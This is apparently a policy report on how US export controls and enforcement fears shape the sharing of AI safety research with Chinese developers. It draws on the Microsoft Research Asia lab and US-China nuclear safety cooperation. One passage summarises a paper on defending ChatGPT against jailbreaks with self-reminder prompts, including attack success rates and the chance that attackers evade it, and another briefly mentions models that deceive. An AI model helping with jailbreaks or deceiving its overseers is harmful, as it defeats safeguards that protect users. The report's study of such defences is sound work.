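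In June 2026, the German company Bosch agreed to pay about $36 million over sensors and software for Huawei. BIS said that Bosch's small American export-control team lacked the expertise to handle a new rule. Bosch had reported itself and cooperated, and became the first company to avoid prosecution under a new Justice Department policy, according to Law360's *Bosch Receives First DOJ Declination Under New Policy*.

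BIS also brings cases over much smaller sales. KPMG's *U.S. BIS reaches settlement with manufacturer for export control violations* (2026) reports that a California manufacturer sold about $400,000 worth of brushes to two listed Chinese companies through distributors. BIS counted 18 violations and imposed a suspended penalty of $1.7 million, more than four times the value of the brushes.

No publicly known enforcement case has concerned AI safety research. The closest well-known precedent for a researcher is probably the case of John Reece Roth, a University of Tennessee professor. In 2008, a jury convicted him of sharing technical data from an Air Force drone project with foreign students. His case involved military research and arms export rules, so it is a poor guide to what would happen to someone who emailed a Chinese developer a test of AI honesty.

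Enforcement is increasing. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* puts civil and criminal penalties at about $324 million in 2025, up from about $16 million in 2024. Cadence's $95 million civil penalty accounts for much of the rise and was almost nine-tenths of the year's civil total. BIS sent 455 warning letters in fiscal 2025 but completed only 53 administrative cases, so a company that commits a minor violation may be more likely to get a letter than a fine.

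The penalties could grow further. Miller Chevalier reports that BIS received an extra $44 million for enforcement in fiscal 2026 and has asked for a $215 million increase for 2027, which would more than double its enforcement team. The Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement* reports that Peters, an enforcement official, has called the present fines insufficient. This news might make lawyers more cautious about all contact with China, even though the recent settlements over China involved commercial sales to restricted customers.

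### Over-compliance in scientific publishing

The clearest example of over-compliance is IEEE's 2019 ban on Huawei employees as reviewers. IEEE lifted the ban less than three weeks after BIS put Huawei on the Entity List, once the government had clarified the rules. This is strong evidence that legal doubt caused the ban. IEEE was not protecting a trade secret and had no commercial reason to turn away reviewers. The same listing led some American companies to withdraw from technical standards work, until BIS wrote a rule to bring them back.

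The IEEE case may be unusual because the restriction was public and Chinese scientists protested. If an American laboratory quietly declines to answer a Chinese developer's email, probably nobody will ask BIS whether the laboratory was too cautious.

An earlier dispute also involved IEEE journals. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* reports that the Treasury Department once ruled that journals needed its permission to edit papers by authors in embargoed countries. It reversed the ruling in 2004. The dispute shows that the government itself can adopt a reading of the law that seems excessive, though China was not one of the embargoed countries.

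The closest recent case is the NeurIPS ban of March 2026, which concerned sanctions rather than the EAR. Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reports that the conference had never before explicitly tied paper submissions to US sanctions compliance. The NeurIPS handbook linked to a broad government database that, according to The Wire China, included the Chinese AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk.

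The NeurIPS case is weaker evidence than the IEEE case that fear of enforcement deters lawful contact, because the NeurIPS organizers blamed a miscommunication with their lawyers. But it shows that a single wrong link can exclude dozens of institutions from lawful exchange. Yasser Roudi, a professor at King's College London, told The Transmitter that the organizers should have said whether they had asked Treasury for a waiver.

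The lasting damage came mostly from the Chinese response. Tang (2026) reports in *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* that the China Association for Science and Technology accused the conference of introducing "political hegemony" into academic exchange. Chinese professional bodies withdrew funding for scientists wanting to attend. A Chinese scientist told The Wire China that many colleagues had decided not to submit papers because people in China might consider it "politically incorrect". American law by then allowed most of these colleagues to take part.

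### Surveys and publication records

Most research on fear among scientists concerns the China Initiative, a Justice Department program against economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022. According to The Wire China, the program ended up targeting mainly scholars of Chinese heritage.

In *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), Xie, Lin and colleagues surveyed 1,304 Chinese-origin scientists with tenured or tenure-track jobs at American universities. They found that 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 42 percent were afraid to conduct research. A survey like this cannot show how many lawful exchanges that fear prevented. Scientists who were already worried may also have been more likely to respond.

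*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) examines the publication records of more than 113,000 scientists from 2010 to 2021. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, began investigating grant recipients' foreign ties in 2018. Afterward, scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues became less productive than those with other foreign collaborators.

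The comparison makes this better evidence than a survey, because events that affected all international research equally should have affected both groups. But the investigations mostly concerned undisclosed ties and funding in the life sciences. An AI company deciding whether to share a test faces different rules and has different reasons for caution.

Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analyzed 1.4 million publications from the past 25 years and told The Wire China that US-Chinese partnership in AI peaked in 2019. The China Initiative and the Huawei listing could explain the decline since then, but so could the pandemic and visa restrictions. The share of joint papers could also fall as Chinese science grows, even if Chinese and American scientists don't avoid working together.

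Individual accounts show that some researchers avoid lawful contact, and help explain why. A computer science professor at an American public university told The Wire China that "everyone tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side". The professor's research is public, so discussing it with Chinese colleagues should raise few problems under the EAR. The professor still limits contact, out of fear of unwanted scrutiny rather than of a particular penalty. Ren Mengye of New York University said people worry about whether to give a talk at a Chinese university at all.

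### Other reasons for silence

An American company may withhold information from a Chinese developer for reasons unrelated to export law. The simplest test is whether it would share the same information with an American competitor. If a laboratory keeps an alignment recipe from every rival, the EAR are probably not the reason it doesn't share the recipe with a Chinese developer.

Publication also helps test whether fear of the EAR is what stops a company from sharing. A company with that fear could post the recipe online, which would take it outside the rules. If the recipe contains nothing dangerous and the company still keeps it secret, the more likely reason is that the recipe is valuable. This test doesn't work for findings that are too dangerous to publish.

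Politics also matters, and is harder to separate from legal fear. In July 2026, US officials threatened Moonshot with sanctions over distillation, and Reuters reported that BIS was also investigating whether Chinese firms, including Moonshot, were illegally using advanced American chips to train models. An American company might stop answering Moonshot's emails because sanctions could soon make the contact illegal, because it didn't want to appear to be helping a company that officials had accused, or for both reasons.

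Chinese developers have their own reasons not to talk to American companies. Reuters also reported that Beijing was considering limiting foreigners' access to Chinese models in retaliation for American measures. Clearer American guidance would do little to encourage an exchange that the Chinese side doesn't want.

Some burdensome restrictions come from government orders rather than over-compliance. Anthropic's worldwide shutdown of two models in June 2026 involved both, since it followed a government order but went further than the order required.

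### The case for caution

Cadence's customer used a different name from the one on the Entity List. Cadence employees knew who the customer was, but an American safety researcher who received a request from "Central South CAD Center" might not. Civil liability is strict, so being deceived might reduce the researcher's penalty without excusing the violation. The Chinese military also wants better AI. FDD cites a New York Times report that the military sought advanced Nvidia chips for units involved in nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and war games. Refusing to give such a recipient detailed technical help would be reasonable.

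A company in doubt can also ask a lawyer or BIS. An experienced lawyer should be able to clear a published paper quickly, and could probably clear sharing a harmless grading rubric with a well-known, unlisted developer after checking the developer's owners and customers. For harder questions, the EAR give BIS 14 days to answer a classification request and 30 days to answer a request for an advisory opinion. BIS's fiscal 2025 report does not include average response times for either.

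License applications took an average of 62 days in 2025 and 60 days in 2024, according to the same report. These averages cover all kinds of items and destinations (about 30,500 applications in 2025), so a novel request involving China could take much longer. Even 30 days is too long for a warning about an attack already under way, though it may be acceptable for a year-long research project.

BIS rarely grants licenses for exports to companies on the Entity List. In the last three quarters of 2025, it granted only 16 new ones, all for unusual situations such as winding down operations in sanctioned countries. An American laboratory that refuses to send unpublished technology to a listed developer is therefore usually following the law rather than being more cautious than it requires.

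Reports conflict on how easy it is to get help from BIS. In March 2025, its head, Jeffrey Kessler, urged staff to limit conversations with exporters to pending license applications, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Industry Preparing for Tighter China Restrictions, Penalties as Questions Surround BIS Policy* (2025). *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* (Timura and Toussaint, 2026) adds that BIS lost expertise when senior career officials left. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) also finds that Commerce is engaging less with industry while emphasizing enforcement.

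BIS, however, says it answered 35,516 phone and email inquiries in fiscal 2025, about 15 percent more than the year before. Both accounts can be true if staff answer many routine questions but avoid difficult ones. A company is less likely to get a useful phone answer to a difficult question, such as whether the rules cover an unpublished alignment method, than to a routine one.

Caution is easiest to justify when a company would be sending detailed unpublished methods to a recipient whose links it can't check, and much harder to justify for a public talk, a question about a published paper or a warning without technical detail.

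### How a study could measure the effect

Researchers could start with an experiment on the lawyers and research managers who make these decisions at AI companies. They could ask participants whether they would share the same harmless test with another developer, telling some that the developer was in Shanghai and unlisted, and others that it was in Toronto. Half of each group would also read that BIS had confirmed in writing that no license was necessary. If this confirmation made participants much more willing to share with the Shanghai developer, legal doubt would be a major cause of refusal. If participants refused the Toronto developer as often as the Shanghai one, trade secrets would be a better explanation.

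A study of real decisions would need records of the exchanges that companies considered and rejected, with the reasons they gave at the time. To distinguish over-compliance from compliance, it would also need to establish whether each exchange would have been lawful. Outside lawyers who didn't know what the company had decided could judge this.

If the Affiliates Rule returns in January 2027, it could provide a test, because it would not change the law for Chinese companies with no listed owners. If American laboratories cut contact with those companies too, and nothing else explained the drop, they would probably be over-complying.

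Companies have good reason to keep records of rejected exchanges private, because they might reveal other exchanges that went ahead without a required license. There may also be too few exchanges for a useful count, in which case the experiment would be more practical.

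## Microsoft Research Asia as a working case

Microsoft has run an AI research lab in Beijing, now called Microsoft Research Asia, since 1998. Whenever Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond, Washington, sends the lab an unpublished research method, the company exports technology to China. The lab is therefore an example of how an American company shares AI research with people in China. It is less useful for understanding exchange between competitors, because Microsoft owns the lab and decides what its researchers may work on.

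### Its results and former staff

Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, chose the AI researcher Kai-Fu Lee to build the lab, which Gates called a way to tap China's "deep pool of intellectual talent". *Microsoft Debates What to Do With A.I. Lab in China* (Weise, Metz and McCabe, 2024) credits the lab with pioneering Microsoft's work in speech, image and facial recognition.

One of the lab's best-known results is the residual network, which four of its researchers described in a 2015 paper. Each block of layers adds a correction to its input instead of computing a completely new result, which lets engineers train networks with many more layers. Large language models use the same technique. Because the paper was public, American and Chinese companies could both use it without a license. Two of the four researchers soon left the lab, Kaiming He for Facebook and Jian Sun for Megvii, a Chinese facial-recognition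 company.

Many other researchers from the lab have gone on to senior jobs in Chinese technology. The newsletter The Abacus names Xiaomi's co-founder Lin Bin, Baidu's chief technology officer Wang Haifeng, and Wang Jian, who created Alibaba's cloud business. The lab's alumni also include senior leaders at SenseTime and DeepSeek, according to *Microsoft retreats in China but AI boom helps it keep a window*, an August 2026 Reuters report carried by The Standard.

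### Its position in 2026

The lab is still open and now also has sites outside China. Microsoft Research's web page about the lab (1998, updated May 2026) lists sites in Beijing, Shanghai, Hong Kong, Tokyo, Singapore and Vancouver. The Singapore site opened in 2025, according to Microsoft Research's *Singapore lab builds connections, drives frontier research in year one* (2026). The lab in China had about 200 staff in January 2024, and no later figure is public.

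Accounts differ on how close Microsoft came to closing the lab. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the company considered closing it but decided to move some top researchers instead. Peter Lee, who then led Microsoft Research, said in January 2024 that there had been "no discussion or advocacy to close" the lab. But four people had told Weise and colleagues that shutting or moving it had come up, and that Microsoft's leaders supported keeping it in China. Lee, who was one of the lab's main defenders inside Microsoft, is now leaving the company, as Stiffler (2026) reports in *Microsoft executives Peter Lee, president of Microsoft Science, and EVP Ryan Roslansky*.

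Microsoft has cut its commercial operations in China more visibly. It has closed at least 15 branch offices and joint ventures there in five years, according to The Standard. *Microsoft cuts hundreds of Azure cloud jobs in China* (Constantin, 2026) reports 200 to 400 job losses in Beijing and Shanghai among cloud staff, not the lab's researchers. In early 2025 Microsoft closed a Shanghai lab for AI and internet-connected devices, according to Fidelity's *Microsoft venture Wicresoft to halt China operations, lay off staff, report says*. That lab does not appear to have been part of Microsoft Research Asia.

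The company has also encouraged staff to leave China. In January 2024, Weise and colleagues reported that Microsoft had opened the Vancouver site and would move some of the lab's researchers there from China. Later that year, Microsoft offered to relocate 1,000 top engineers, and about a third accepted, according to Reuters's sources. The news site TechCentral reported that most of the engineers were Chinese citizens and that the destinations were the United States, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand. Microsoft confirmed that it had made offers but gave Reuters no further details. The figures seem to cover engineers across its Chinese operations, so they don't show how many people left the lab.

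Many senior engineers went to Chinese universities and technology companies instead, where they could do advanced research and stay near their families. Moving research out of China can therefore send experienced people to the competitors that worried US officials.

### Microsoft's limits on the lab

Microsoft told Weise and colleagues that the lab restricts work related to quantum computing, facial recognition and synthetic media (AI-generated images, audio or video). The company also said it blocks hiring or working with students and researchers from universities affiliated with China's military. People with knowledge of the matter said that researchers in China could not join the small teams at Microsoft that had early access to OpenAI's GPT-4.

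The GPT-4 limit probably went further than export law required. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, almost two years before BIS created an export control entry for model weights, and using a model over a network does not give the user its weights. Microsoft may have been protecting its partner's trade secrets or avoiding political criticism. The Standard attributes the limits on Microsoft's Chinese engineers' access to advanced technology partly to US export controls on AI models, but BIS never enforced the 2025 entry. Controls on advanced chips better explain any shortage of computing power in Beijing.

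Members of Congress have also asked about the lab. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told lawmakers in 2023 that the company did not conduct research on quantum computing and other sensitive technologies in China, according to The Standard. That is a stronger claim than Microsoft's later reference to "restrictions" on quantum research, which could still allow some of it. At a Senate hearing on AI in September 2023, Smith said China accounted for 1.5 percent of Microsoft's sales, or roughly $3.2 billion.

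### Transfers inside the company

Under the EAR, sending something out of the United States is an export even if it goes to a company's own subsidiary. Before a safety team in Redmond emails an unpublished test to colleagues in Beijing, it has to check the test's classification, recipient and use, just as it would before sending the test to a Chinese competitor.

Microsoft could transfer most alignment work to the lab, because the lab is not on the Entity List and the methods are probably EAR99. Sharing a biology test whose answer key explains how to produce a listed pathogen probably needs a license, even if the recipient has worked for Microsoft for 20 years. BIS sometimes gives subsidiaries of American companies better terms, as in License Exception ACE for cybersecurity tools, but it has no general exception for sharing within a company.

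Shared computer systems make this harder to manage. If staff in Redmond keep the answer key in a company library that automatically copies its files to a server in Beijing, the copying could itself be an export, because it transmits the file out of the United States. The EAR's provision for encrypted files doesn't apply when a company deliberately stores them in China. Microsoft would have to keep the answer key out of the copying system and prevent Beijing staff from opening the original.

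Research that starts in Beijing may fall outside the EAR. Under Part 734, the EAR cover technology that is in the United States or originated there, along with some foreign technology that contains or derives from controlled American technology. If Beijing researchers invent a test using only public papers, they can generally discuss it with a Chinese company without involving the EAR. Sending the test to Redmond is an import, but if engineers there improve it and send it back, that is an export, and the Beijing lab has to treat the improved version as American technology.

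The lab's incident work must also comply with the Justice Department's data rule. The rule has an exemption for corporate groups, but it probably wouldn't cover sending the lab a large set of American users' chat logs. Microsoft headquarters could send the findings without the logs, or check whether the work could go ahead under the rule's security requirements.

**Staff who move abroad.** A Chinese researcher who transfers from Beijing to Vancouver counts as Chinese under the EAR until they become a Canadian permanent resident. Until then, the Vancouver office must follow the deemed-reexport rules before showing them controlled American technology. A researcher who moves to Redmond on a work visa comes under the deemed-export rule instead, until they get a green card.

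Moving to Vancouver still removes some practical obstacles. Two people told Weise and colleagues that researchers there can freely use the computing power and OpenAI systems needed for advanced research. This access is compatible with the nationality rules, and Microsoft doesn't have to send advanced chips to China for researchers in Canada.

### How the lab shares safety research

Microsoft Research lists "AI and society" among the lab's research areas, and its academic collaborations include a program called Societal AI. *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders* (2023) is a better guide to how safety work can leave the lab. Two of the lab's researchers wrote it with co-authors at Tsinghua University, the University of Science and Technology of China, the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, and Sony.

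The paper tests a simple defense in which the system adds an instruction to behave responsibly before the user's question and a similar reminder after it. In the experiments, this cut the success rate of jailbreak attacks on ChatGPT from about 67 percent to about 19 percent. The defense does not change the model's weights, so another developer can try it without help from Microsoft. The results come from an early version of ChatGPT, and attackers who know about the reminder may find ways around it.

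The team published the work in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence*, so any Chinese developer could use the method without an export license. The exclusion for manuscripts also let the team exchange drafts before publication. No private transfer of a safety method from the lab to a Chinese developer is publicly known, though such a transfer might never become public.

### Talent for America or for China

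The lab's defenders argue that Microsoft gets research and people it could not easily find elsewhere. Weise and colleagues report that Peter Lee and Kevin Scott, the company's chief technology officer, have supported the lab, arguing that it produced critical breakthroughs. Smith said that countries succeed when they "learn from the world" and that "guardrails and controls are critical, while engagement remains vital". Reuters' sources said Microsoft stayed in China partly to keep access to engineers there.

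American companies have used residual networks for a decade, which is strong evidence for part of this argument. It is harder to show that the guardrails work. No publicly known export-control case involves the lab, but the law permits most of what its critics object to, so a lack of violations would not address their objections.

*Microsoft Aided an Adversary's AI Ambitions*, a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank, argues that Microsoft trained thousands of Chinese scientists and engineers and became "something of a finishing school for China's tech elite". It notes that several of DeepSeek's top engineers had worked at Microsoft's AI lab in China. In January 2024, Republican senator Josh Hawley called for Microsoft to close the lab, writing that "No American company should be partnering with China in any way on AI", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's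 Beijing AI Lab Faces Mounting Pressure Amid US-China Tech War*.

The careers of former staff are the critics' best evidence. A researcher who spends five years at the lab learns how to choose problems, run large experiments and manage a team, and can take those skills to a Chinese company. Export law can restrict sharing an unpublished American method with a new employer on the Entity List, but it doesn't stop a Chinese citizen in Beijing from changing jobs.

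A list of successful alumni can't show how much difference the lab made, because Microsoft hired people who were already among the best in their field. Some would probably have led Chinese companies anyway, while others might have moved to the United States. The critics' argument is stronger for the lab's first decade, when China had fewer places to do this kind of research, than for 2026, when engineers can leave Microsoft for a Chinese developer and continue their work there.

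The Dispatch's *Microsoft, China, and the Future of Artificial Intelligence* raises two more specific concerns. Megvii, which has supplied surveillance equipment to officials in Xinjiang, reportedly trained its facial-recognition software on a public Microsoft database. The lab's researchers also wrote a series of papers with scientists linked to the National University of Defense Technology, the military university in the Cadence case. Megvii didn't need a research partnership to use a public database, so that example is an argument against publishing the data. The joint papers are a better argument for limiting contact, because co-authors can learn things from one another that readers of the finished paper can't. Microsoft's stated ban on working with military-affiliated universities addresses this problem, if the company applies it consistently.

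### A subsidiary and a separate company

The lab's legal lessons apply fairly directly to other Chinese recipients, because the EAR treat a company's own Beijing lab much like an unlisted Chinese developer. The lab's long history makes it hard to argue that American law forbids all AI research exchange with China.

The lab's practical lessons apply less well to sharing with a separate company. Within its own lab, Microsoft can choose who works on a project, inspect the computers and discipline an employee who forwards a file. Once it sends a test to another developer, it must rely on a contract and on what that developer says about its customers. Microsoft also has little commercial reason to withhold a useful safety method from its own researchers, but giving one to a competitor could cost it sales. We therefore can't tell from the lab's experience how much Microsoft would share with a Chinese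 competitor if the legal doubts disappeared.

The lab's researchers could still help companies exchange safety information by turning American safety work into public tests that Chinese developers could use. They could publish a test in Chinese, present it at an open conference in Beijing and answer questions about the published version. But if they privately gave a Chinese company an unpublished method from Redmond, they would transfer American technology to a new user inside China, and would need a license if that company were on the Entity List.

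## The precedent of nuclear safety cooperation with China

Starting in the 1980s, American companies and government laboratories helped China run safer nuclear reactors, even though China had nuclear weapons. The nuclear export rules have provisions specifically for safety assistance, which the EAR mostly lack outside cybersecurity.

### Who licenses what

Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act requires the United States to have a cooperation agreement with a country's government before American companies can export reactors or nuclear fuel there. The United States and China signed one in July 1985, and it took effect that December. But Congress set nonproliferation conditions, and exports could not begin until President Clinton certified in 1998 that China had met them. A successor agreement took effect in October 2015 and runs for 30 years.

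Neither agreement approved any particular export, so a company also needs authorization from the agency that controls what it wants to send. Steptoe's *US Government Revises Export Controls Regarding Commercial Nuclear Commerce with China* explains that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses nuclear materials and equipment under 10 CFR part 110. The NRC considers, among other things, whether an export would be "inimical to the common defense and security". The Energy Department controls technology and technical assistance under 10 CFR part 810, so an engineer's advice can need its approval. The Commerce Department licenses more ordinary equipment, such as turbines and generators.

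Part 810 lets companies send much civil reactor technology to approved destinations without asking first, though they must report what they send. The list now has 51 destinations, according to NNSA's *U.S. Department of Energy streamlines American civil nuclear exports to Thailand* (2026). China has a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States but is not on the list, as Morgan Lewis' *DOE Adds Thailand to Part 810 ‘Generally Authorized’ Destination List* (2026) points out. A company that wants to give a Chinese plant unpublished reactor technology therefore usually needs specific authorization from the Secretary of Energy. Part 810, like the EAR, does not cover published information or the results of fundamental research.

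### The safety provisions in part 810

Two provisions make an exception to this for safety. The June 2026 text of eCFR's *§ 810.6 Generally authorized activities* allows Americans to help "prevent or correct a current or imminent radiological emergency" at a safeguarded facility. "Safeguarded" generally means that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nobody diverts the facility's nuclear material to weapons. The emergency must seriously threaten people outside the site, and the Energy Department must judge that there is no other way to deal with it. The American company must notify the department in writing and can go ahead if the department doesn't object within 48 hours.

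The other provision covers "operational safety information or assistance" for existing safeguarded civilian reactors abroad. It is slower, because the company can help only if the department approves in writing within 45 days of the notice. The company must supply the information required for an ordinary application and identify the safety standards that its help will address. The provision's main benefit is the deadline, since the department still reviews the help. If the department doesn't reply, the company has no approval.

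Neither provision covers the most sensitive technology, such as uranium enrichment.

The operational-safety and emergency provisions probably both cover some Chinese reactors. The operational-safety provision requires the country to have a safeguards agreement with the IAEA or "an equivalent voluntary offer", but not to be on the list of approved destinations. As a recognized nuclear-weapon state, China doesn't have to put its civilian plants under safeguards, but it has voluntarily offered some of them for inspection. The emergency provision has no separate country test.

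The condition on the individual plant is harder to meet. Neither provision clearly covers a Chinese reactor where the IAEA does not apply safeguards, and a reactor still under construction does not count as an "existing" one. Section 810.6 doesn't name China, so a company would want the Energy Department to confirm this reading before relying on it.

Section 810.6 also authorizes State Department-approved exchange programs and work by full-time IAEA staff. Inside the United States, a Chinese engineer lawfully employed at an NRC-licensed plant can receive reactor technology after signing a confidentiality agreement and being cleared to enter without an escort. The employer must report the access. These conditions depend on the person's job and the plant's security, whereas under the EAR's deemed-export rule, the first consideration is nationality.

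### What the United States shared

*A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) says China was "a latecomer in all and eager to learn". Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and later led many exchanges with Chinese scientists.

Yanliang Pan writes in a history of these contacts for the *Foreign Service Journal* that in 1981 the United States began helping China build a civilian nuclear safety regulator "nearly from scratch". Help with nuclear security and safeguards followed in 1984. By the late 1980s, Chinese specialists were spending months or years at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and American national laboratories. Many then took senior posts at home and introduced American practices there. AI companies have no comparable program, and a Chinese engineer who spent a year with an American safety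 team would learn much that is never published.

The largest commercial transfer was the AP1000, a reactor designed by the American company Westinghouse. In an accident, it can cool itself for about three days using gravity and natural circulation, without outside power or action by its operators. The US government endorsed the sale and a technology transfer in 2006, and China became the first country to build the design. American engineers later applied lessons from the Chinese project to the Vogtle plant in Georgia. China now operates more AP1000 reactors than the United States does, and also builds its own version.

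The two governments also opened a nuclear security center outside Beijing in 2016 to train specialists and test equipment for protecting and tracking nuclear material. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes technical projects that Stanford University ran with Chinese experts from 2014 to 2020, on subjects that included nuclear and radiological terrorism.

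It is hard to say how much safer all this made Chinese plants. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, told Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy that supported Ding's research, that in nuclear power and civil aviation "China has achieved a remarkable safety record". New Paradigms Forum's *Competitive Strategy vis-a-vis China* argues that Chinese officials put expansion ahead of safety and that regulators couldn't keep up. Both could be right, since those pressures could still cause an accident despite the good record so far. American training probably helped, but China also learned from France, Russia and the IAEA.

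### How the cooperation shrank

Contacts between the two countries' weapons laboratories were the first to end. In May 1999, a House committee led by Representative Christopher Cox published a report accusing China of stealing design information about advanced American nuclear weapons. The scandal ended the laboratories' exchange program, which Hecker had started. Civilian cooperation continued, and the AP1000 sale came later.

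The United States tightened restrictions on civilian nuclear cooperation with China in 2018. Pan attributes the change to fears of technology theft and military use, and to a wider US strategy of competing with China. The Justice Department had accused Chinese hackers of breaking into Westinghouse's systems while the company was negotiating the lawful transfer of its technology. In 2016, prosecutors also charged China General Nuclear (CGN), a state-owned company, with illegally obtaining American nuclear know-how. US officials worried that China might adapt power-reactor technology for naval vessels.

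The new policy set a presumption of denial for applications involving CGN and for many new technology transfers, but left room for existing projects. It ended a planned reactor project between Bill Gates's nuclear company, TerraPower, and China National Nuclear Corporation. Yet in 2022, the NRC amended a license for coolant-pump parts at two Chinese AP1000 plants (Habighorst, *Issuance of License Without Waiting for Expiration of 30 Days Public Notice*). In February 2025, the American manufacturer Curtiss-Wright applied to export six more pumps for a new unit at one of those plants (NRC, *Curtiss-Wright Corporation; Export License Application*, 2025).

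The US government further restricted nuclear exports to China in August 2023. Hogan Lovells' *US agencies impose new export controls on civil nuclear items to China* reports that the Commerce Department's new controls covered turbines, generators and containers for nuclear material. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also suspended the general licenses that had allowed some exports of nuclear material and deuterium, a form of hydrogen, so exporters now have to apply for specific licenses (NRC 2023).

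In mid-2025, a dispute over tariffs and rare earths spread to nuclear trade. Reuters' *US suspends licenses to ship nuclear plant parts to China, sources say* (2025) reported that Commerce had suspended licenses to supply parts and equipment to Chinese nuclear plants, affecting business worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Commerce did not answer Reuters' questions about the nuclear restrictions, but a spokesperson had said on May 28 that the department was reviewing strategically significant exports to China and had in some cases suspended existing licenses or added license requirements during the review.

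That July, the United States lifted its curbs on chip design software and ethane. NTD's *US Lifts China Export Curbs on Chip Design Software, Ethane* reported that the status of the nuclear suspensions was unclear. A few days later, when jet engine exports resumed, Mexico Business News' *US Lets GE Resume Jet Engine Exports to China’s COMAC* reported that the nuclear equipment was still blocked. No formal announcement lifting the suspensions is known as of December 2026.

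The safety provisions of part 810 would not have solved this problem, because they cover know-how and assistance, while the suspended licenses covered equipment. In principle, an American engineer could have been allowed to explain why a Chinese plant's pressure gauge was failing while the supplier had no license to send a new one. AI safety work could have the same problem if a company were allowed to explain a test but not to provide the software or computing power to run it.

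American and Chinese experts have continued to meet unofficially on nuclear security, a subject their governments once handled directly. The security center outside Beijing hosted a dialogue on July 28 and 29, 2026, according to NTI (2026), the American nonprofit that helped organize it. NTI says that strategic competition has "derailed official engagement on nuclear security".

### Helping a rival secure its weapons

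Both governments want to prevent reactor meltdowns, so cooperating on reactor safety is easier than cooperating on the safety of nuclear weapons. A lock that prevents unauthorized use of a weapon makes everyone safer, but explaining how the lock works may reveal something about the weapon. A government with better locks might also be more willing to spread its weapons among more military units.

*Keep Your Enemies Safer* (Ding, 2024) examines when states give rivals nuclear safety and security technology. It compares American dealings with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, China in the 1990s, Russia after the Cold War, and Pakistan around 2000.

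The Soviet case involved permissive action links, coded locks that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorization. American officials described the general idea publicly in 1962. Soviet engineers were able to design their own locks, so the United States could encourage them to do so without sending a device or a blueprint.

In Ding's account, a state can pass on a simple safety idea fairly easily, even to an enemy. More complex systems depend on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain by doing the work and can't fully write down. To transfer it, scientists on both sides have to work together long enough to learn what they can discuss without giving away weapon designs. A political decision to help isn't enough if those relationships don't exist.

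A 1994 agreement let American and Russian weapons laboratories exchange unclassified technical information on warhead safety and security, and their scientists worked together for years. Pakistan accepted American training and equipment after the September 11 attacks, but the United States did not share its most advanced weapon locks. Pakistani officials reportedly worried that American devices might contain a hidden way to disable their weapons.

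China falls between these cases. Its weapons scientists were interested in American safety technology, and the two sides began to cooperate through the laboratory exchanges of the 1990s. According to Pan, the Americans offered their knowledge of how to track nuclear material and verify arms control agreements. But the United States never transferred its advanced locks, and after the Cox report the scientists lost the contact that might have led to a deeper exchange.

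Four cases can't prove this explanation. Russia in the 1990s was short of money and on fairly good terms with Washington, while the United States and China had little trust even before 1999. Friendly governments also make it easier for scientists to meet, so good scientific relationships may be partly a result of political will. Still, friendship doesn't easily explain the Soviet case, because the United States publicized the locks in the year of the Cuban missile crisis.

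The United States also gained from the earlier contacts. Pan writes that a Chinese physicist arranged for American laboratory scientists and intelligence staff to visit nearly all of China's nuclear weapon facilities. Information from the visits about the geology and depth of the test tunnels later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese weapons more precisely. This supports the argument that contact helps Americans learn about China, and also explains why Chinese officials might be wary of similar visits to AI laboratories.

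### How well the comparison fits AI

The part 810 provisions apply to particular places, such as a reactor with a known location and operator. At a safeguarded reactor, inspectors check what happens to the nuclear material. This gives the Energy Department some assurance that American help is going to a civilian plant, although the inspectors don't certify that the reactor is safe. An alignment recipe, by contrast, can be copied and used on any number of models, and no international inspector can tell the American company whether one of them is for the army.

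The nuclear provisions also depend on a government office that knows the subject and on standards an applicant can cite. AI companies have fewer agreed standards, and BIS issues no general approvals for safety work. Copying the whole nuclear system would make most AI safety exchange harder, because its default rule for China is stricter. An engineer may wait 45 days for permission to advise a Chinese reactor operator, but needs no license to email a harmless honesty test to an unlisted Chinese developer. The emergency and operational-safety provisions are more useful as a model for drafting rules on AI safety information that does need a license.

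Another difference is that American and Chinese utilities don't compete for customers, so an American utility loses none by explaining what went wrong at its plant. After the Chernobyl disaster, nuclear operators set up the World Association of Nuclear Operators, through which members, including Chinese ones, privately exchange incident reports and review each other's plants. American and Chinese AI developers often compete for the same customers, and the methods they would share may be part of what they sell.

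Nuclear safety also overlapped with capability. The AP1000's cooling system is both one of its main safety features and a selling point, so China could not get the safer reactor without getting a better one. In 2006, the US government decided that this tradeoff was worth it. By 2018, it was much more worried about what China might do with American reactor technology. The problem is sharper for alignment training, because the same change can make a model both more honest and more useful within weeks of being shared.

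RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws a cautious lesson from the weapon locks. It accepts that the United States may want to make competitors safer in its own interest, but suggests that the "safer bet" may be to avoid technical matters and discuss risk management protocols or incident reporting. This would help Chinese capabilities less, but it would also exclude most alignment techniques, which a Chinese laboratory may need more than protocols if it knows its model is deceptive.

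RAND also concludes from the case that experts who have dealt with each other before can cooperate more easily later. If Ding is right about tacit knowledge, this matters for AI companies that expect to share safety methods through publication alone. A developer can copy a simple defense from a paper, such as adding a reminder to a prompt. But running a large alignment program takes judgment about which results to distrust and when a model only appears to have improved, and engineers may need to talk to people who have done it. The two countries would struggle to arrange those conversations for the first time during an emergency.

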